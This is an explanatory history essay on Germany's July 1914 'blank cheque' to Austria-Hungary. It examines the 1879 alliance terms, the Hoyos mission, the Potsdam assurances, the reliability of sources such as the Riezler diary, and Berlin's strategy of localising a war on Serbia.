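# Germany's blank cheque to Austria-Hungary in July 1914 and the risk of backing a reckless ally

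## Who were Germany and Austria-Hungary to each other in 1914?

On 5 and 6 July 1914 Germany assured its ally Austria-Hungary of support against Serbia, whatever the Austro-Hungarian government chose to do. Historians call this the blank cheque. Three weeks later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and a week after that Germany, Russia, France and Britain were also at war. Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, ranks the assurance among the most controversial decisions in modern history. Some historians read it as an attempt to turn a regional crisis into a European war, others as an effort to keep a war in the Balkans small.

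Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, but their alliance covered a Russian attack, not Austria-Hungary's own quarrels in the Balkans, so Germany did not have to give the blank cheque.

### The empire and its southern neighbour

Since 1867 Austria-Hungary, or the Habsburg Monarchy, had consisted of two states under one ruler, who was emperor in Austria and king in Hungary. Each state had its own constitution, parliament, administration and citizenship laws, but they shared a foreign ministry, an army, a currency and a trade policy. Austria-Hungary was the second-largest state in Europe by area. Its people included Germans, Hungarians, Czechs, Poles, Ukrainians, Croats, Serbs and Italians, and the monarchy as a whole had no official language. A regiment had to use any recognised language that at least a fifth of its recruits spoke.

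1914-1918-online's *Austria-Hungary* (2021), an encyclopedia article on the empire at war, disputes the view in older histories that this mixture was fatal to the empire. It points to the empire's industry, its universities and a literacy rate in the Austrian half close to that of France. But for understanding July 1914, the leaders' beliefs matter more than whether they were right. Many of the generals and aristocrats around the emperor thought that party politics and national quarrels were weakening the state, and some of them believed war would solve the problem.

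In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, two formerly Ottoman provinces that it had occupied for thirty years. Serbia, a small kingdom on Austria-Hungary's southern border, had hoped to take the provinces and so reach the sea. Russia, Serbia's protector, was still too weak after losing a war to Japan to stop the annexation. Serbia then won a good deal of territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) describes a shift of power that menaced Austria-Hungary's southern frontier.

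Austria-Hungary feared Serbia's influence as well as its troops. Many of the emperor's subjects spoke the same language as the Serbs across the border, and a successful Serbia might draw them away, as Piedmont had drawn away the empire's Italians half a century earlier. The military danger was still some years off. The Balkan Wars had depleted Serbia's money, weapons and ammunition, and in the spring of 1914, according to Stevenson, the country was searching desperately for rifles. The Austro-Hungarian officers who wanted a war wanted it soon because Serbia would grow stronger and Russia, which was rebuilding its army, would before long be able to protect it.

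### Sarajevo, 28 June 1914

Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne, toured Sarajevo, the Bosnian capital, with his wife Sophie on 28 June. A group of young assassins was waiting along the route. One threw a bomb that missed the archduke but injured people in the car behind. Later that morning Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot the couple dead as they drove to visit the wounded.

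Princip and two of the others had been living in Belgrade, the Serbian capital. According to 1914-1918-online's article on the murders, operatives of the Black Hand gave them money, weapons and basic training there. The Black Hand was a secret organisation led by Dragutin Dimitrijević, the chief of Serbian military intelligence. Men inside the Serbian state had therefore armed the killers. This does not show that the Serbian government ordered the killing, although the war party in Vienna claimed to have proof that the government was involved.

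Stevenson suggests that Dimitrijević may have mistaken the archduke for the leader of Austria-Hungary's war party. Franz Ferdinand had in fact resisted calls for war on Serbia, and his death removed one of the few people with the standing to refuse them. 1914-1918-online's history of the July crisis stresses that a European war was still not inevitable. Some statesmen pressed for mediation until the last moment, while others sought a local war and accepted the risk that it would spread.

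### The treaty of 1879

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, and Count Julius Andrássy, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, negotiated the Dual Alliance of 7 October 1879. Russia had left the Congress of Berlin in 1878 resentful of Germany, which had helped to block its advance in the Balkans. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Dual Alliance with Austria (October 7, 1879)*, Bismarck wanted to tie Austria-Hungary to Germany in case of a conflict with Russia. He first proposed a pact against attack by any power, but Andrássy rejected this and they agreed on a narrower one.

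In the Dual Alliance, the casus foederis, the event that obliges an ally to act under a treaty, was above all a Russian attack. The collection *Primary Documents* reprints the five articles, of which the first two matter most here. Under Article 1, if Russia attacked either empire, the other had to help "with the whole war strength" it possessed, and neither could make peace alone. Under Article 2, if another power such as France attacked, the ally owed only benevolent neutrality, unless Russia supported the attacker, either by joining in or by taking military measures that threatened the victim. Article 1 then applied in full.

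An Austro-Hungarian attack on Serbia fits neither article, since Austria-Hungary would be the attacker. In the preamble, the two emperors also promised never to let their "purely defensive agreement" develop "an aggressive tendency in any direction". Even if the Sarajevo murders had counted as a Serbian attack, Germany would have owed only friendly neutrality as long as Russia stayed out. This was consistent with Bismarck's general policy. In 1887, when the two empires renewed their separate alliance with Italy, he was anxious to keep Germany out of Balkan wars, partly for the sake of relations with Russia.

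The treaty was less clear about the case that every government had to consider in July 1914, in which Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia and Russia then attacked Austria-Hungary in Serbia's defence. Article 1 contains no exception for an ally that has provoked the attack, so Germany could have cited it as a reason to fight, but it could also have cited the preamble as a reason to stay out. Berlin was therefore free to tell Vienna in advance that it would not back a war that Austria-Hungary started. If it gave no such warning, it risked being drawn into one. Russian mobilisation alone, without an attack by anyone, did not meet the terms of either article.

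Article 4 made the treaty secret, though the two governments had agreed to warn the tsar, at least confidentially, if his armaments came to look threatening. But Kaiser Wilhelm I told the tsar of the treaty by letter on 4 November 1879, less than a month after the signing, and part of the text appeared in the German official gazette in 1888.

### How unequal were the allies?

The economic figures below come from 1914-1918-online's *Organization of War Economies (Austria-Hungary)* (2016), and the army figures from the same encyclopedia's general article on the empire.

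| | Austria-Hungary | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Population, 1913 | 50.6 million | 65.0 million |
| GDP, 1913 (in 1990 dollars) | $100.5 billion | $237.3 billion |
| GDP per head, 1913 (in 1990 dollars) | $1,986 | $3,648 |
| Defence spending, 1910–13 | 2.8% of GNP | 4.2% of GNP |
| Men available on mobilisation, 1914 | 1.8–2 million | 2.4 million |

Germany's advantage over Austria-Hungary looks modest in manpower, but it spent far more on defence. Multiplying each country's output by its rate of defence spending gives a German figure roughly three and a half times the Austro-Hungarian one. The calculation is crude, but the order of magnitude is probably right. The Austro-Hungarian emperor commanded the army, but the Austrian and Hungarian parliaments voted its budget and had kept it short of money for decades. The military's share of the state budget fell from 24.1 per cent in 1870 to 15.7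 per cent in 1910. About a quarter of Austria-Hungary's male citizens were called up, against 40 per cent in Germany. Manfried Rauchensteiner notes in *The First World War* that the army had fewer battalions in 1914 than in 1866, the year Prussia defeated it, although the population had grown by around 20 million.

Austria-Hungary could reasonably expect to beat Serbia on its own, but not if Russia, which could mobilise 3.4 million men, fought on Serbia's side. A war on Serbia therefore made sense only if Germany would either frighten Russia off or help to fight it.

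Germany needed Austria-Hungary too. 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Austria-Hungary)* (2016), by Günther Kronenbitter, describes how the two general staffs divided the work. In a war on two fronts, Germany would send most of its army against France, while Austria-Hungary would attack the Russians and pin them down until German troops could come east. Italy and Romania were also formal allies, but unreliable ones. Austria-Hungary was therefore the only great power Germany could count on, and Germany's war plan depended on the Austro-Hungarian army. For this reason alone, refusing to support Austria-Hungary in July would have looked risky to German leaders.

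### People and dates

On the German side:

- Wilhelm II, German Emperor (Kaiser) and grandson of Wilhelm I, whose word counted for most in matters of war and the army.
- Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor and head of the civilian government.
- Gottlieb von Jagow, the state secretary for foreign affairs, away on his honeymoon when the Austro-Hungarian request arrived.
- Arthur Zimmermann, Jagow's deputy, who stood in for him.
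- Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff and nephew of the more famous general of the same name.
- Heinrich von Tschirschky, the ambassador in Vienna.

On the Austro-Hungarian side:

- Franz Joseph, emperor of Austria and king of Hungary, eighty-three years old.
- Leopold Berchtold, foreign minister for both halves of the monarchy.
- Alexander Hoyos, head of Berchtold's private office and a leading hawk, who carried the request to Berlin.
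- Ladislaus Szögyény, the ambassador in Berlin, whom Berchtold thought too old for the task.
- Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, chief of the General Staff, who had urged preventive war so often that he lost his post in 1911, only to get it back a year later.
- István Tisza, prime minister of Hungary, who at first opposed a war.

| Date (1914) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Princip kills Franz Ferdinand and Sophie in Sarajevo |
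| 5 July | Hoyos arrives in Berlin; Wilhelm II promises support |
| 6 July | Bethmann Hollweg confirms the promise |
| 7 July | Ministers in Vienna discuss war; Tisza objects |
| 14 July | Tisza gives way |
| 19 July | Ministers in Vienna settle the text of an ultimatum to Serbia |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary delivers the ultimatum, with 48 hours to reply |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the demands; Austria-Hungary breaks off relations |
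| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilisation; Germany demands that Russia halt its own |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

Russia, France and Britain formed a looser alignment, the Entente. France had a military alliance with Russia; Britain had no such obligation to either.

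### Six terms for an unequal alliance

Germany was the patron in the alliance, the stronger party that promises support and suffers much of the harm if things go wrong. Austria-Hungary was the client, or junior ally, the weaker party that receives the promise and decides how to act on it. It was an unusual client because it was a great power of fifty million people with the same treaty rights as Germany, but it depended on German help in any war with Russia.

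Abandonment is an ally's failure to give support when it is needed, or its departure from the alliance. Vienna had to fear that Germany would not support it against Russia, and Berlin had to fear that a disappointed Austria-Hungary would gradually leave the alliance. Entrapment is the opposite risk, in which an ally emboldened by a promise of support pulls its partner into a war the partner does not want. Austria-Hungary could do this to Germany by attacking Serbia and bringing in Russia.

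Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. A government in Vienna that was sure of the German army could press Serbia harder than one that expected to face Russia alone. Much of the risk also transferred to Germany, because after 6 July Vienna would choose whether and how to attack Serbia, while Germany would have to fight Russia, and very likely France, if the choice turned out badly.

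The term "entrapment" needs more care than the others. It fits Germany only if its leaders did not want the war they got, and historians of the blank cheque disagree about whether they wanted it.

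## What exactly did Germany promise on 5 and 6 July 1914?

The blank cheque covered a war with Russia as well as one with Serbia. Wilhelm II gave the promise orally after lunch on Sunday 5 July, and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg confirmed it the next day, but nobody signed anything. The evidence is mostly telegrams and reports by the Austro-Hungarian diplomats who received the promise, plus one short telegram from Bethmann Hollweg to his own ambassador. The two sides' versions differ in tone, so how unconditional the promise seems depends partly on which side one believes.

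### The week before

At first the German diplomats closest to the matter advised caution. According to *The First World War*, Tschirschky told Berchtold that starting a war without being sure of Italy and Romania looked very risky. In Berlin, Zimmermann reminded the Russian ambassador that a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would at once set Bulgaria against Greece, and that nobody could foresee what would follow.

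On 30 June Tschirschky (1914), in *Kaiser Wilhelm on Austria's Ultimatum, July 1914*, reported that even moderate people in Vienna wanted to settle accounts with the Serbs for good. He wrote that he was taking every opportunity to dissuade them from hasty steps. He added that Austria-Hungary was not the only country in the world and owed its allies some consideration.

Wilhelm II wrote angry notes on this report. Next to the remark about settling accounts, he wrote "Now or never!" Next to the ambassador's advice, he demanded to know who had authorised it, called it utterly stupid and wrote that Austria alone should decide what to do. He added that if things went wrong later, people would say Germany had been opposed. Bülow (1922), in *Die Krisis*, a defence of German policy, dates the notes to 4 July. If that is right, Wilhelm had already made up his mind to support a move against Serbia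 and to leave the decision to Vienna a day before anyone from Vienna asked him.

Vienna did not know this. Wilhelm had stayed away from the archduke's funeral, and Tschirschky had no instructions. The best hint came from Victor Naumann, a German journalist with good contacts in the Berlin Foreign Office, who called on Hoyos on 1 July. By Hoyos's account, Naumann told him that soldiers and diplomats in Berlin were less averse to a preventive war against Russia than they had been a year earlier. He added that Wilhelm would support Austria-Hungary, this time as far as war, if Vienna approached him in the right way while he was still shocked by the murders. Naumann held no office and could make no commitments, but Hoyos wrote up the conversation. *The First World War* recounts that Hoyos then volunteered to go to Berlin.

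### What Hoyos carried

Hoyos took two documents to Berlin, a long memorandum on the Balkans and a personal letter from Franz Joseph to Wilhelm. The memorandum was originally written for a quite different purpose than requesting help in a war. Gooss (1919), in *Das Wiener Kabinett und die Entstehung des Weltkrieges*, traced its history through the drafts in the Vienna archives, which the new Austrian republic had commissioned him to study.

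In May 1914 Baron Flotow, a diplomat at the foreign ministry, wrote a paper about Romania. Romania was secretly allied to the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, but it was drifting towards Russia and was on good terms with Serbia. Flotow wanted Romania's king, Carol, to declare publicly for the alliance in return for a guarantee of Romania's border with Bulgaria. Carol might then help to reconcile Serbia with Austria-Hungary, which would treat Serbia generously.

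In mid-June Berchtold asked another official, Baron Matscheko, to turn these ideas into a memorandum for the German government. Matscheko's second draft, finished on 24 June, still offered Serbia political and economic concessions if Romania could persuade it to change its attitude. Berchtold then had the passage on Romania rewritten. The new version treated Romania as all but lost, proposed an alliance with Bulgaria instead, and dropped the idea of winning Serbia over through Romania.

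According to the memorandum's postscript, the ministry had just finished the text when the news came from Sarajevo. In 1919, someone who had been well placed in 1914 claimed in a Vienna newspaper that the final editing took place after the murders, and Gooss could not rule this out. Even in its final form, though, the body of the memorandum proposed alliances with Bulgaria and Turkey and precautions against Romania. Only the postscript dealt with the murders. It declared the conflict with Serbia unbridgeable and called on the monarchy to tear apart the net that its enemies were drawing over it.

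The letter went further. Berchtold's office drafted it on 2 July, once it was clear that the two emperors would not meet at the funeral. The *Autograph Letter of Franz Joseph to the Kaiser* (Franz Joseph, 1914) blamed the murders on Russian and Serbian agitation and traced the threads of the plot to Belgrade. Franz Joseph conceded that the Serbian government's complicity would probably be impossible to prove, but wrote that his government would still aim to isolate Serbia and make it smaller. He argued that a lasting peace required Serbia to be "eliminated as a political factor in the Balkans" and that the agitators in Belgrade could not go unpunished.

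In his letter, Franz Joseph did not use the word "war" or ask outright for a promise of military help. But Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, thought the letter might make Berlin nervous, and shortly before noon on 5 July he telegraphed Berchtold to ask for milder wording. He wanted to replace the reference to eliminating Serbia with one to forcing it to give up its aggressive activity, and to delete the word "unpunished". His request came too late, because Hoyos had left with the letter the evening before.

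Wilhelm probably promised to fight beside the Austro-Hungarian army without having seen its General Staff's latest assessment, which was very gloomy. On 1 July Berchtold asked Conrad, the chief of the General Staff, what the loss of Romania would mean in a war, intending to show Wilhelm the answer. Conrad replied the next day that Austria-Hungary could not make up for the strength Russia would gain. Gooss found no sign in the files that anyone passed this on to Berlin.

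### Lunch at Potsdam on 5 July

After handing the documents to Szögyény on Sunday morning, Hoyos went to the Foreign Office and told Zimmermann that the monarchy would not accept the murder without acting. Zimmermann answered that the Germans had been rather afraid of this. According to *The First World War*, Zimmermann apparently also put the likelihood of war at 90 per cent if Austria-Hungary moved against Serbia.

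Szögyény had meanwhile been invited to lunch with the imperial couple at the New Palace in Potsdam, outside Berlin. The fullest account of what happened there is the telegram the ambassador sent to Berchtold at 7.35 that evening (Szögyény-Marich, 1914, *The “Blank Check”*). He reported that Wilhelm read both papers carefully in front of him. Wilhelm first replied that he had expected firm action against Serbia, but that because of what Franz Joseph had written, he had to reckon with "a serious complication in Europe" and did not want to give a definite answer before consulting the chancellor.

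This was a sensible reply, but Wilhelm changed his position after lunch. Szögyény again stressed the gravity of the situation, and Wilhelm authorised him to report that "in this case, too" Austria-Hungary could count on Germany's full support. Wilhelm said he still had to speak to Bethmann Hollweg but did not have the slightest doubt that the chancellor would agree.

Gooss points out that the phrase "in this case, too" is not very precise. The case Wilhelm had last mentioned was a serious European complication, which suggests that the promise covered a wider war, not just a campaign against Serbia. The rest of the telegram supports this reading, since Wilhelm said that Germany would take Austria-Hungary's side even in a war with Russia. He attached no condition about who started the war, whereas the treaty of 1879 would at least have given Germany room to argue about that.

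Wilhelm also advised Austria-Hungary not to wait. He said Russia would be hostile but was "not at all ready for war" and would think hard before fighting. He would regret seeing Austria-Hungary miss such a favourable moment if it really considered military action necessary. So he not only permitted an attack on Serbia but also recommended that it come soon.

Wilhelm, who had set no conditions on a war with Serbia, was much cooler about the memorandum's main proposal, a treaty with Bulgaria. He disliked the idea and distrusted Bulgaria's king, but he would not object if the treaty contained nothing directed against Romania and Vienna informed Romania about it.

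### The Potsdam consultation

Late that afternoon Wilhelm called in some of his senior soldiers, among them Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, and Hans von Plessen, his adjutant-general. Bethmann Hollweg and Zimmermann also came to Potsdam. Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, was away taking a cure at a spa. Wilhelm read out Franz Joseph's letter and asked whether the army was ready. Falkenhayn said that it was and asked whether he should begin preparations, but Wilhelm said no.

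Plessen noted in his diary that those present thought that the Austrians should move against Serbia as soon as possible and that Russia would stay out. But Falkenhayn wrote to Moltke the same evening that the two documents had not convinced him that Vienna had firmly decided on anything, and that the chancellor seemed just as doubtful. He added that Moltke did not need to cut his spa cure short.

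This meeting was small and hurried. It was not the "crown council" of later rumour, at which Wilhelm, his generals, leading bankers and Austro-Hungarian statesmen supposedly decided on a European war. Falkenhayn's letter suggests that nobody examined the promise more closely partly because some of those present doubted that Vienna would ever use it.

Wilhelm did consider a larger war possible. Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* describes Wilhelm asking the arms manufacturer Gustav Krupp whether German industry could survive a big war on several fronts, and Krupp said yes. The book links this conversation to Wilhelm's study of the documents on 5 July, but other historians place it in Kiel the following evening, when Wilhelm was on his way to his summer cruise.

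### The chancellor's answer on 6 July

Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg gave Szögyény his assurance on 6 July, though some summaries, including Mulligan's, date it to 5 July. On the evening of 5 July Szögyény wrote that he would be able to consult the chancellor "tomorrow". In his *Telegram to the German Ambassador at Vienna*, Bethmann Hollweg (1914) wrote on 6 July that Szögyény had delivered the letter "yesterday" and that he had replied to the ambassador "today". The confusion may go back to Berchtold, who had asked Szögyény to see the chancellor on 5 July if at all possible, at his country house if necessary.

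Bethmann Hollweg had a night to think before he received Szögyény and Hoyos on Monday 6 July, with Zimmermann present. Wilhelm had expressly left room for his opinion, so he could have added terms to Sunday's promise, but he added none. He told them that it was not for Germany to advise Austria-Hungary on its policy towards Serbia, but that Germany would support it with all its strength. According to Szögyény's report of the conversation, Germany would give this support whatever Vienna decided.

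The Germans asked what should become of Serbia after a victory. *The First World War* recounts that Hoyos, who had no authority to answer, said that dividing the country between Romania and Bulgaria would be advantageous. He may have been improvising or repeating office gossip. Tisza in particular rebuked him severely afterwards. Hoyos later claimed that the Germans only wanted to hear a clear aim, and that any would have satisfied them.

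On the timing of a war, Hoyos said only that it would come sooner or later. In his report to Franz Joseph he added that if he had wanted the chancellor's personal opinion, Bethmann Hollweg would have told him that, if war was inevitable, now was better than later. This is strange, since Hoyos apparently did not ask the question. Hoyos also had instructions to tell Berlin that Vienna would keep its plans from Italy, the third member of the alliance, because the Italians might talk and would probably want compensation.

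### Can the Austrian reports be trusted?

The Austrian reports may be unreliable. Hoyos wanted a war, and he helped to write the accounts Vienna received of what the Germans had said. Franz Joseph and Tisza would need persuading, and a firm and urgent German promise was the best argument for war he could bring them. Szögyény was over seventy, and Gooss thought that his way of reporting cast doubt on his messages in general. An Austrian report deserves less weight where it is the only evidence, as it is for the chancellor's view that war now was better than war later.

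Hoyos and Szögyény may have made the Germans sound more eager than they were, but German documents confirm the main points of their account. In notes for his own officials on Tschirschky's report, Wilhelm had already demanded speed and taken the view that the decision was Austria's. Bethmann Hollweg confirmed in his telegram that Germany would leave the Serbian question to Vienna and would stand by its ally.

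### How blank was the cheque?

The best evidence for a more limited promise is the wording of Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's telegram to Tschirschky. Most of it concerns Bulgaria and Romania, and only the last two sentences deal with Serbia. In the first, he writes that Wilhelm could not interfere in Austria-Hungary's dispute with Serbia, as it was outside his competence. In the second, he writes that Franz Joseph could rely on Wilhelm to "faithfully stand by Austria-Hungary", as his alliance and their old friendship required.

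The telegram contains no call for war or request for haste. A defender of Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg could argue that it merely restated the alliance, which did not oblige Germany to support an attack on Serbia. Some historians also report that he deleted the words "under all circumstances" from an earlier draft's promise that Wilhelm would stand by Austria-Hungary. The English versions of the telegram give only the text he sent, so they cannot confirm or disprove this. If the report is true, it suggests that he saw a danger in such open-ended language.

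This defence has two weaknesses. First, Bethmann Hollweg marked the telegram confidential and for Tschirschky's personal information. The Austro-Hungarian ministers would judge the promise by what Szögyény and Hoyos told them, so careful drafting in a message to a German ambassador could not restrain them. Second, the two sentences on Serbia together amount to a blank cheque, because Germany gave up any say in what Austria-Hungary did to Serbia and then promised to stand by Austria-Hungary regardless. A patron that wanted to limit its risk would have insisted on a say because it was promising support.

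Several terms that Germany could have asked for are missing from the record of both days:

- An agreed war aim. The Germans asked about one, but they accepted an unauthorised answer from Hoyos and did not make their support depend on it.
- A look at the demands on Serbia. Nobody in Berlin asked to approve them, or even to see them, before giving the promise. Four days later, Tschirschky (1914), in *Germany and the Ultimatum*, reported that Berchtold was considering demands that Serbia could not possibly accept.
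- A deadline. Wilhelm urged speed, but only as advice. When he later read that Vienna would wait until the French president had left Russia, all he did was write "What a pity!" on Tschirschky's report.
- A right to be consulted. Bethmann Hollweg expressly declined to advise on Serbia.
- A way out. Support did not lapse if Serbia gave in, if Austria-Hungary refused mediation, or if Russia and France prepared to fight.

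Wilhelm plainly assumed that Austria-Hungary would act soon and that Russia would probably hold back, but neither he nor Bethmann Hollweg made German support depend on either assumption. Hoyos wrote that he travelled back to Vienna "in high spirits".

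## Why did Berlin expect a war on Serbia to stay local?

The German government wanted what it called localisation, meaning that Austria-Hungary would fight Serbia while the other great powers stood aside. It expected Austria-Hungary to strike at once and the rest of Europe to accept the result. It also thought that Russia was not ready for war, that the tsar would not defend the killers of an archduke, and that France and Britain would hold him back. Some of these expectations were doubtful even in early July, because they conflicted with what German leaders themselves believed about Austria-Hungary and Britain.

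Germany's leaders backed Austria-Hungary partly because similar tactics had worked the year before. They also feared losing their only dependable ally, and many thought a general war, if it had to come, would go better for Germany in 1914 than a few years later.

### Restraint in 1912, support in 1913

In late 1912, during the First Balkan War, Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support, then withdrew it. Britain had warned Berlin that it might not stay neutral if an Austro-Hungarian attack on Serbia grew into a European war. According to Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), Wilhelm II then summoned his generals and admirals to a meeting that historians call the war council. They decided to drop the support and to put off any general war until the summer of 1914, when a large army bill would have taken effect and the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea would be wide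 enough for the newest battleships. Moltke said that war was better sooner, and one of the admirals noted his dismay at the delay.

Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had his own reasons for restraint. *The illusion of limited war* (Jarausch, 2012; first published 1969) describes him as working above all for better relations with Britain and urging moderation on Vienna throughout the Balkan Wars. Britain helped keep those wars from spreading.

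In October 1913 Germany tried the opposite policy. Serbian troops were still occupying parts of Albania, a new state that the great powers had agreed to create. On 18 October Austria-Hungary gave Serbia eight days to leave. Wilhelm publicly supported Austria-Hungary, neither Russia nor France came to Serbia's aid, and Serbia gave in on 20 October.

October 1913 was a poor guide to July 1914, though it was easy to conclude from it that restraint annoyed Vienna and gained Germany little, while a short ultimatum with German backing made Serbia yield and kept Russia quiet. In 1913 Serbia was defying a decision that Russia itself had accepted, and Vienna was only asking it to leave another country's territory, so Russia could let Serbia back down without risking Serbian independence. The demands of 1914 concerned how Serbia governed itself, and Russia, having disappointed Serbia the previous autumn,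 had more reason not to do so again.

Bethmann Hollweg saw some of this danger. In April 1914 he wrote to a friend that Russia was bracing for new trouble in the Balkans. He added that the situation could become very serious if Vienna again pursued a policy of prestige without being able to back it up.

### The last dependable ally

On the evenings after he gave his assurance to Szögyény, Bethmann Hollweg discussed the decision at his country house with his assistant Kurt Riezler, a young official. Riezler's diary, which Jarausch quotes, records the chancellor describing an old dilemma. Whenever Austria-Hungary wanted to act in the Balkans, it complained that Germany had pushed it if Berlin encouraged it, and that Germany had abandoned it if Berlin discouraged it. Bethmann Hollweg thought that if Vienna felt abandoned now, it would turn to the Western powers and Germany would lose its "last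 important ally". He thought the position was worse than in 1912, because this time Austria-Hungary was the injured party and would be harder to restrain.

Jagow, the state secretary for foreign affairs, made much the same argument on 18 July in a private letter to Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, who had criticised the policy. He wrote that if Germany held Austria-Hungary back, the monarchy would lose its last chance to recover politically and would decay faster. He conceded that Austria-Hungary could not be kept alive for ever, but thought Germany needed it for now.

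The government also made this argument publicly in the White Book it used to justify its policy in August 1914, extracts of which appear in *The July Crisis*. It claimed that Germany could no longer count on Austria as an ally if Russian pressure weakened it. It also admitted having been "perfectly aware" that a war on Serbia might bring in Russia. The White Book was wartime propaganda, and its account of who was to blame deserves little trust, but this admission is easier to believe because it did not help Germany's case.

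Austria-Hungary seems unlikely to have formally changed alliances in 1914, because Russia was its main rival and France and Britain were on Russia's side. A more realistic worry was that it would become too weak, or too resentful, to fight when Germany needed it. Bethmann Hollweg told Riezler that it was already incapable of going to war for German interests. He also remarked that Germany had a chance of winning if war came from the east, so that Germany was fighting for Austria-Hungary. A war that began with Serbia therefore had a military attraction for him, since Austria-Hungary could hardly stay out of it.

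### Did Riezler rewrite his diary?

Much of what historians know about Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's thinking comes from Riezler's notes. Bethmann Hollweg's own papers have not survived, and Afflerbach (2008), in *Ein Fukuyama seiner Zeit?*, calls the notes the only source for his thinking. But the original entries for July 1914 are lost, and Riezler reworked the surviving versions later, according to 1914-1918-online's *Riezler, Kurt* (2016). Leo Baeck Institute's *Meine liebe Käthe* reports that Riezler's brother Walter destroyed the pre-war volumes after Riezler died in the 1950s.

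Riezler's diary came out in 1972, during a bitter quarrel among historians. In 1961 the Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer had argued that expansionist aims drove German policy in the war. Until then, most German historians had believed that all the powers slid into it. The diary's editor, Karl Dietrich Erdmann, was a declared opponent of Fischer. *Weltherrschaft durch Hegemonie* (1972) recounts that he persuaded Riezler's daughter to allow publication although her father's will was against it. For some years afterwards, other scholars could not see the manuscripts. Fischer accused Erdmann of selecting passages to make Germany look better.

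Another historian, Bernd Sösemann, eventually got access to the papers and compared them with the edition. He objected mainly to the quality of Erdmann's editing. Erdmann had tidied up Riezler's jumble of notebooks and loose sheets without mentioning the extensive crossings-out. Afflerbach thinks these objections have since faded, and he cites Volker Ullrich's 1997 judgement that the doubts about the July notes had mostly proved unfounded. Sösemann has published a critical edition of the entries from 7 July to 15 August in *Die „Juli-Krise“ im Riezler-Tagebuch* (2014).

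If Riezler rewrote the entries, he may have made Bethmann Hollweg look more far-sighted and more troubled than he was. He had less reason to invent the chancellor's readiness to risk a world war, because it damages the chancellor's reputation. A letter from Riezler to his fiancée, Käthe Liebermann, dated 22 August 1914, also supports the diary. In it he called the war "not wanted, but still calculated", and wrote that it had broken out at the most opportune moment. Afflerbach notes that Riezler mixed reporting with reflection, so it is often unclear whether a thought was Bethmann Hollweg's or his own. The diary is therefore most reliable where other German documents from July agree with it, and least reliable as evidence for the chancellor's exact words.

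### The Bavarian report of 18 July

Bavaria, a kingdom within the German Empire, kept its own legation in Berlin. On 18 July its chargé d'affaires, Schoen, sent Munich a long account of German policy. He had spoken to Zimmermann, to the Foreign Office's specialists on the Balkans and the Triple Alliance, and to a counsellor at the Austro-Hungarian embassy. He wrote that Berlin had given Hoyos a "blank authority" and had agreed to whatever Vienna decided, even at the risk of war with Russia.

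In November 1918 Kurt Eisner, the revolutionary prime minister of Bavaria, published a shortened version of Schoen's report. He kept the passage on the blank authority and left out most of the material on localisation. Dirr (1925) printed the two texts side by side in *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch*. Defenders of Eisner's version replied that localisation was a lie for the public and that the secret aim was a European war.

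The full text makes this hard to believe. Schoen was writing confidentially to the head of his own government, and he openly described a different deception, in which Germany would claim that Austria-Hungary's move had surprised it as much as anyone. He also reported that Germany would not mobilise, and that its soldiers were to persuade the Austro-Hungarians to leave part of their army unmobilised too, above all the troops in Galicia, on the Russian border. Anyone who wanted a European war would have had no use for this precaution, which was meant to prevent one by giving Russia no cause to mobilise and so force Germany and France to follow.

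Localisation was also part of Berlin's thinking before mid-July. Jarausch notes that the Foreign Office had drafted its instruction to Lichnowsky on the subject by 7 July, the day after the chancellor gave his assurance.

### What had to go right

Berlin's plan depended on a quick attack, which would leave the other powers no time to intervene and Serbia no time to avert war. On 11 July Riezler summed up the plan as "a rapid fait accompli and afterwards friendship towards the Entente". When a Frankfurt newspaper predicted that Vienna would act in short, swift strokes, Bethmann Hollweg wrote "Very good" on the cutting. According to Schoen, Berlin regretted Vienna's delay partly because Serbia might use it to offer satisfaction of its own accord, under Russian and French pressure.

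Germany's plan needed Austria-Hungary to act quickly, but German leaders considered their ally indecisive and had no good reason to expect speed. Falkenhayn doubted on 5 July that Vienna would act, and Jagow and Zimmermann still doubted it on 18 July. Zimmermann called Austria-Hungary the new sick man of Europe and suspected that the more timid officials in Vienna were almost sorry that Germany had not urged caution. Vienna took more than two weeks to deliver its ultimatum.

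The other powers also had to accept the outcome. Schoen reported that this would depend largely on what Austria-Hungary wanted. Berlin thought the war could probably be kept local if Austria-Hungary only punished Serbia, but that wider complications were unavoidable if it also demanded territory. Yet in the same report Schoen set out ideas for redrawing Balkan borders. Romania might receive the area around Vidin, and Greece would give Kavala to Bulgaria and get compensation in Epirus. Montenegro could expand into northern Albania in return for giving up a mountain that Austria-Hungary was likely to want. A German diplomat in Vienna was told to hint that, if Austria-Hungary made large gains, it should give Italy the southern Trentino.

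The German Foreign Office regarded annexations as the most likely cause of a European war even as it worked out how to compensate the neighbours for them. By 28 July Bethmann Hollweg was complaining that Vienna would not tell him its programme, though he could have asked about it on 6 July. He noted that the Austro-Hungarians behaved like lambs in St Petersburg while their embassy in London boasted about giving Serbian land to Bulgaria and Albania.

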